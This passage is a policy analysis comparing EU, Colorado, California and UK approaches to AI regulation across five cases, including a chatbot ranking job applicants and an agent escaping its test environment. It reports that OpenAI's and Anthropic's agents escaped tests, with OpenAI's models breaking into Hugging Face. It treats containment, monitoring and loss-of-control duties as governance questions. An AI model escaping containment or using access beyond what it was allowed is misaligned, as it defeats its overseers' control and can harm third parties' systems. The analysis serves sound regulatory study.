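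Publishing a model is hard to regulate at the point of use because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The business committee therefore lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among its ten gaps. In 2024 the UK government saw an emerging consensus that the most powerful models might need testing before release, including those intended for open release, although it thought openness had been beneficial overall.

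Ball agreed that open models help competition, science and the spread of technology. In April 2025 he judged that the benefits of even the most capable ones probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change. He added that one can oppose publishing the most advanced models without opposing open models in general. Most open-weight models are far from the frontier, so a rule for the few most capable ones need not affect them. But to write such a rule, legislators would have to use a capability or computing threshold after all.

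### Before anyone uses the model

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, when no hospital, employer or school was using them. Sector regulators would have had no reason to know about the tests, and a rule that applies only once a customer deploys a system would have taken effect too late.

Chi Onwurah of the Commons technology committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later, the business committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap. It also found insufficient controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally.

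One could stretch the idea of context to cover this, since a developer that tests a model's hacking ability is using the model in a particular setting with particular dangers. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens this way, with rules on containment, training and accidents. These rules concern how the laboratory keeps a pathogen inside, so governments do not need to predict what anyone will eventually do with it.

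A similar rule for AI laboratories would fit Wang and colleagues' advice to strengthen whatever stops a risk from becoming a harm. It would need a regulator with the right to inspect developers' premises and tests, and Britain has no such regulator. It would also place a duty on developers, and inspectors would still have to decide which of a company's many experiments were dangerous enough to need containment.

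## How would each approach handle the same five cases?

A rule helps in a particular case only if it applies in time and binds someone who can prevent the harm. It also matters what the rule requires of them and what lawful uses people lose as a result. These questions are easiest to answer when an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, because legislators anticipated that use and listed it.

### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

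Suppose the recruiter at the haulage firm pastes the forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The company that built the model also supplies the chatbot, so it is the developer, and the haulage firm is the deployer. The danger is that the chatbot ranks women or disabled people too low.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does not ban ranking job applicants with AI, but Annex III lists recruitment as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that entry covers any ranking that appreciably influences the choice, even if the recruiter makes the final decision. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably does not apply, because scoring people on their work history is likely to count as profiling.

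The same chatbot can do other hiring work that the guidelines treat as harmless. A tool that only writes job descriptions from qualifications a recruiter has already set is exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is high-risk. Tools that flag discriminatory wording in an advert or help an applicant tailor a CV are outside the list of high-risk uses. The recruiter could ask one chatbot for most of this, but the Act classifies the system as a whole, so a general chatbot's classification cannot change from one request to the next.

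The duties of the developer and the haulage firm depend on how the developer presents the chatbot. If the developer advertises it for every kind of task and does not rule out hiring, the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk from the start. The developer then has a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The haulage firm has only a deployer's duties, which include overseeing the ranking and telling applicants about it.

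If the developer's terms and all its other materials consistently forbid using the chatbot for hiring, the chatbot is no longer high-risk when the developer sells it. The haulage firm becomes the provider by using it to rank applicants, just as the school did by using an assistant to mark exams, and the developer does not have to help. The ban therefore moves most of the work from the developer, which could fix the model, to the haulage firm, which cannot.

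The same words have no effect if the developer's advertising shows recruiters using the chatbot. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many suppliers of general-purpose AI explicitly market it for human resources and recruitment. If the guidelines keep their current wording, many developers will have to change their advertising or comply. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

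The EU duties start on 2 December 2027, and even then an older chatbot may be exempt. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems of a type that was already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly, as the European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 of the Omnibus. Developers update chatbots so often that the exemption may not last long, though it is unclear whether putting a new model behind the same website counts as a significant change.

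A discriminatory ranking could also be a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the amended text from Osborne Clarke. The duty to report such incidents starts on the same date for listed uses, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Omnibus also allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or disability to look for bias, but with only forty applicants, the haulage firm probably could not tell bias from chance.

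### The same ranking in Colorado

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending lawsuit delays it. The law applies if the chatbot's ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A recruiter who only asks the chatbot to summarise each CV for human review is probably outside the law, even though a summary can leave out an applicant's best job.

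The employer must give notice before it uses the tool, and a link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain the part the tool played and how to request details of the data used. If the applicant asks for a human review, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the ranking. Most of these requirements help applicants after a rejection and do little to prevent a biased ranking.

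A developer that markets its chatbot for hiring must describe the chatbot's known limitations and tell employers about material updates. This helps small employers, who can rarely negotiate for such notice.

If the developer's terms forbid hiring, the employer's duties are less clear. The law excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content if an acceptable use policy prohibits using the output in important decisions and the chatbot is not advertised, configured or "intended by a person" for that use. The law does not specify whose intention counts. If "a person" includes the employer, the haulage firm loses the exclusion by setting the chatbot to rank applicants, and owes them notice and review. If only the developer's intention counts, the applicants get neither, even though the employer has broken the developer's policy. The first reading seems better because under the second,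 the employer benefits from breaking the terms. The attorney general can adopt rules to clarify the law.

The developer is in a strong position on either reading. It does not have to document a use it never marketed or licensed the chatbot for. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the developer is also not liable under the law for uses it did not intend, advertise or agree to.

Both the EU and Colorado therefore give developers a reason to ban hiring uses in their terms of use, but neither requires them to make the chatbot refuse hiring tasks. Employers who follow the terms cannot use a tool that the law allows, and applicants may lose protection when employers ignore the terms.

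A capability threshold adds almost nothing here, since even a mediocre model can rank people unfairly, but a duty of care could do more. Colorado's original AI Act would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments, but the new law drops both, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Ordinary negligence law is a poor substitute because courts rarely award damages for a missed job alone, so rejected applicants would usually have to rely on discrimination law.

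### Sexual images of real people

The EU's ban on intimate images applies to the supplier of a general image tool before anyone is hurt, and the supplier can prevent much of the harm with filters. The ban also covers businesses that use the tool to make such images, but people who do so privately are subject only to other laws.

The ban itself prevents little lawful use. Recital 12 allows for medical images, virtual fitting rooms and edits that expose no more of the body, such as changing a background. Under the recital, tools built for intimate images should also have a reliable way of recording consent. An adult performer could therefore use a specialised tool if a general one refused to edit her pictures.

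A capability threshold does not cover most image generators because they are too small. A duty of care binds the supplier, but a court would usually enforce it only after somebody had made the picture. A deployment-context obligation could require a photo studio to check for consent, but it would not affect someone using the tool at home.

### A teenager in crisis

When a teenager turns to a general chatbot in a crisis, the company running it may be the only other party that can see the conversation. California's companion-chatbot law, which probably covers general assistants with a memory, requires that company to have a procedure for suicidal users in place in advance. This restricts little lawful use because other conversations can continue. The EU's lists do not include this case.

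A duty of care requires more than a crisis procedure. For example, the developer may have to notice that someone is getting worse over several months. So far, families have used it only to sue after someone was hurt. A developer that fears lawsuits may also cut off sensitive conversations that would have helped.

A school that supplies the chatbot can assign someone to watch for trouble, so deployment-context obligations make sense for school accounts. They do not help a teenager who opens an account at home.

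### A criminal group breaks into networks

Laws against hacking apply before the harm occurs and don't restrict lawful uses. They govern the attackers, who could certainly prevent the harm but have already decided to cause it.

A capability threshold works better because it binds the developer, which can test the model before release, vet customers and watch for attacks. These controls also make the model harder for security researchers to use, because their requests look much like an attacker's. A duty of care could make a developer liable for ignoring an account it knew was being used to attack people. But the victim might have to prove that the attackers could not have done the same damage with another model.

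Duties at the point of use can do little to stop a criminal group, but they can require its potential targets to protect themselves. EU law already requires organisations such as banks and large hospitals to secure their networks, whichever model the attackers use.

### An agent leaves its test environment

If an agent escapes from a test before release, there may be no customer and no harmful use to ban. The developer can prevent such an escape by isolating the test, limiting the agent's access and monitoring what it does. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of loss of control. They must also give the people responsible for such risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's report on that commitment. Those people need the resources because somebody has to be able to stop a test that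 other employees want to finish.

A duty of care covers the same precautions, but usually only once an outsider has suffered harm and sued. Either approach makes testing somewhat less realistic, because testers cannot see everything a model would do online if it has no internet access.

### The answers side by side

Each cell gives, in order, when somebody can enforce the rule, whom it binds, what they must do, and what lawful use it costs.

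| Case | Use list | Capability threshold | Duty of care | Deployment-context obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Before harm; developer or employer; test, document and oversee; ranking by small employers | Does not apply | Before harm, if a statute creates it; developer and employer; check for bias; some cheap ranking | Partly before harm; employer; notify, explain and review; very little |
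| Sexual images | Before harm; supplier and business users; block or avoid making the images; some consensual editing | Rarely applies | Usually after harm; supplier; reasonable safeguards; some consensual editing | Before harm; business users; check consent; very little |
| Teenager in crisis | Before harm, in some states; chatbot operator; crisis procedure; very little | Doubtful; developer; assess the risk; very little | After harm; developer; reasonable safeguards; some sensitive conversations | Before harm, if a school or clinic supplies the chatbot; that organisation; supervise; very little |
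| Criminal break-ins | Before harm; the criminals; obey the law; nothing | Before harm; developer; test, vet and monitor; some security research | After harm; developer; reasonable safeguards; some security research | Before harm; the targets; secure their networks; nothing |
| Agent leaving a test | Does not apply | Before harm, unless testing is exempt; developer; assess and contain; some realistic testing | After harm; developer; contain and monitor; some realistic testing | Does not apply |

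Some of these answers depend on how the laws are classified. The EU's ban on intimate images is on a prohibited-use list, but for general tools it works by requiring adequate safeguards. If the list covered only tools *meant* for making such images, it would miss the general image tool, and the case would count as handled by the duty of care. California's companion-chatbot law could also move to the last column, since it binds the company that operates the chatbot. That would make deployment-context obligations look better, although for a product like ChatGPT the operator and the developer are the same company.

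The threshold approach may not cover the teenager's case, because a developer could argue that emotional reliance is not specific to the most capable models and so is not a systemic risk. No court has ruled on that argument.

The most important dispute concerns the escaped agent. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A developer could argue that it had planned an isolated test, and the Commission could answer that the test was no longer isolated once the agent reached other companies' computers. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale.

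One could also treat the developer's laboratory as a deployment context and require containment there. That would change the last cell in the table, but the rule would in effect be a duty on developers.

### What officials have enforced

None of the new hiring rules applied yet in early December 2026, so an employer could not have broken them, but it still had to obey discrimination and data protection law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had blocked enforcement of Colorado's original Act on 27 April.

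Colorado's legislature does not seem to expect much enforcement of the new law at first. It gave the state's law department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

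The EU is also short of the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline of 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which does not create the same presumption.

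There is little evidence yet of how well the laws work in the other cases either. The EU's image ban had applied for only a few days, no chatbot lawsuit had reached a verdict, and the Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic over their escaped agents. Most of the table therefore compares what the laws require.

### Which approaches cover each other's gaps?

In hiring, deployment-context obligations work best alongside duties on developers, because the employer knows the job and the developer can look for bias across thousands of rankings. When a developer markets its chatbot for hiring, Colorado requires the developer to document the tool and the employer to review decisions, and a court can divide the fault for discrimination between them. Contracts generally cannot shift one company's share to the other. This arrangement fails when the developer's terms forbid use in hiring, even though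 the developer can still see the requests. The EU Council's 2022 proposal would have made suppliers act against misuse they detected. A similar rule would restore much of the missing protection, but it would also mean more monitoring of customers' work.

A use list and a duty of care work well together on sexual images. The list identifies the harm clearly enough for a regulator to act before anyone suffers it, and the duty prevents suppliers of general tools from citing the tools' other uses as a defence. The two work less well for a teenager in crisis, because nobody has described a harmful conversation as clearly.

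For break-ins and escaped agents, a capability threshold can require precautions early, and a duty of care can make a developer liable if it takes too few. Test results also make it harder for the developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This could discourage developers from testing, since the results could be used against them. A law that relies on both approaches should therefore make the tests compulsory.

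Capability thresholds also give deployment-context obligations time to work. If a developer restricts a model that can find security flaws, banks can use the delay to fix those flaws before a cheaper or open-weight model can find them too. The delay achieves little if nobody requires the banks to act, and the banks may not have enough time if the developer releases the model to everyone at once.

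Use lists and deployment-context obligations are weaker outside the hiring case. Both depend on somebody recognising a particular use, so neither covers the escaped agent. Capability thresholds and duties of care cover more of the five cases, but they do so mainly by binding developers, so they are much less effective when a developer is abroad or has published its model.

All four approaches can fail when someone abroad strips the safeguards from a small open-weight model and offers it as a free companion app. The model is below any capability threshold. A state's companion-chatbot law may apply, but officials have to find the operator. The original developer can argue that somebody else removed the safeguards. No school or clinic supervises the conversation when a teenager uses the app at home. App stores and payment companies could block some of these products, but not a program that people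 download directly from a website.

All four approaches can also fail in the hiring case. If the recruiter uses a personal chatbot account and tells nobody, the haulage firm does not know it has duties, and the rejected applicants do not know they have rights. The only record of the ranking outside the recruiter's account may be on the developer's servers. If the developer's terms forbid using the chatbot for hiring, neither the EU's high-risk rules nor Colorado's new law requires the developer to check for such use.
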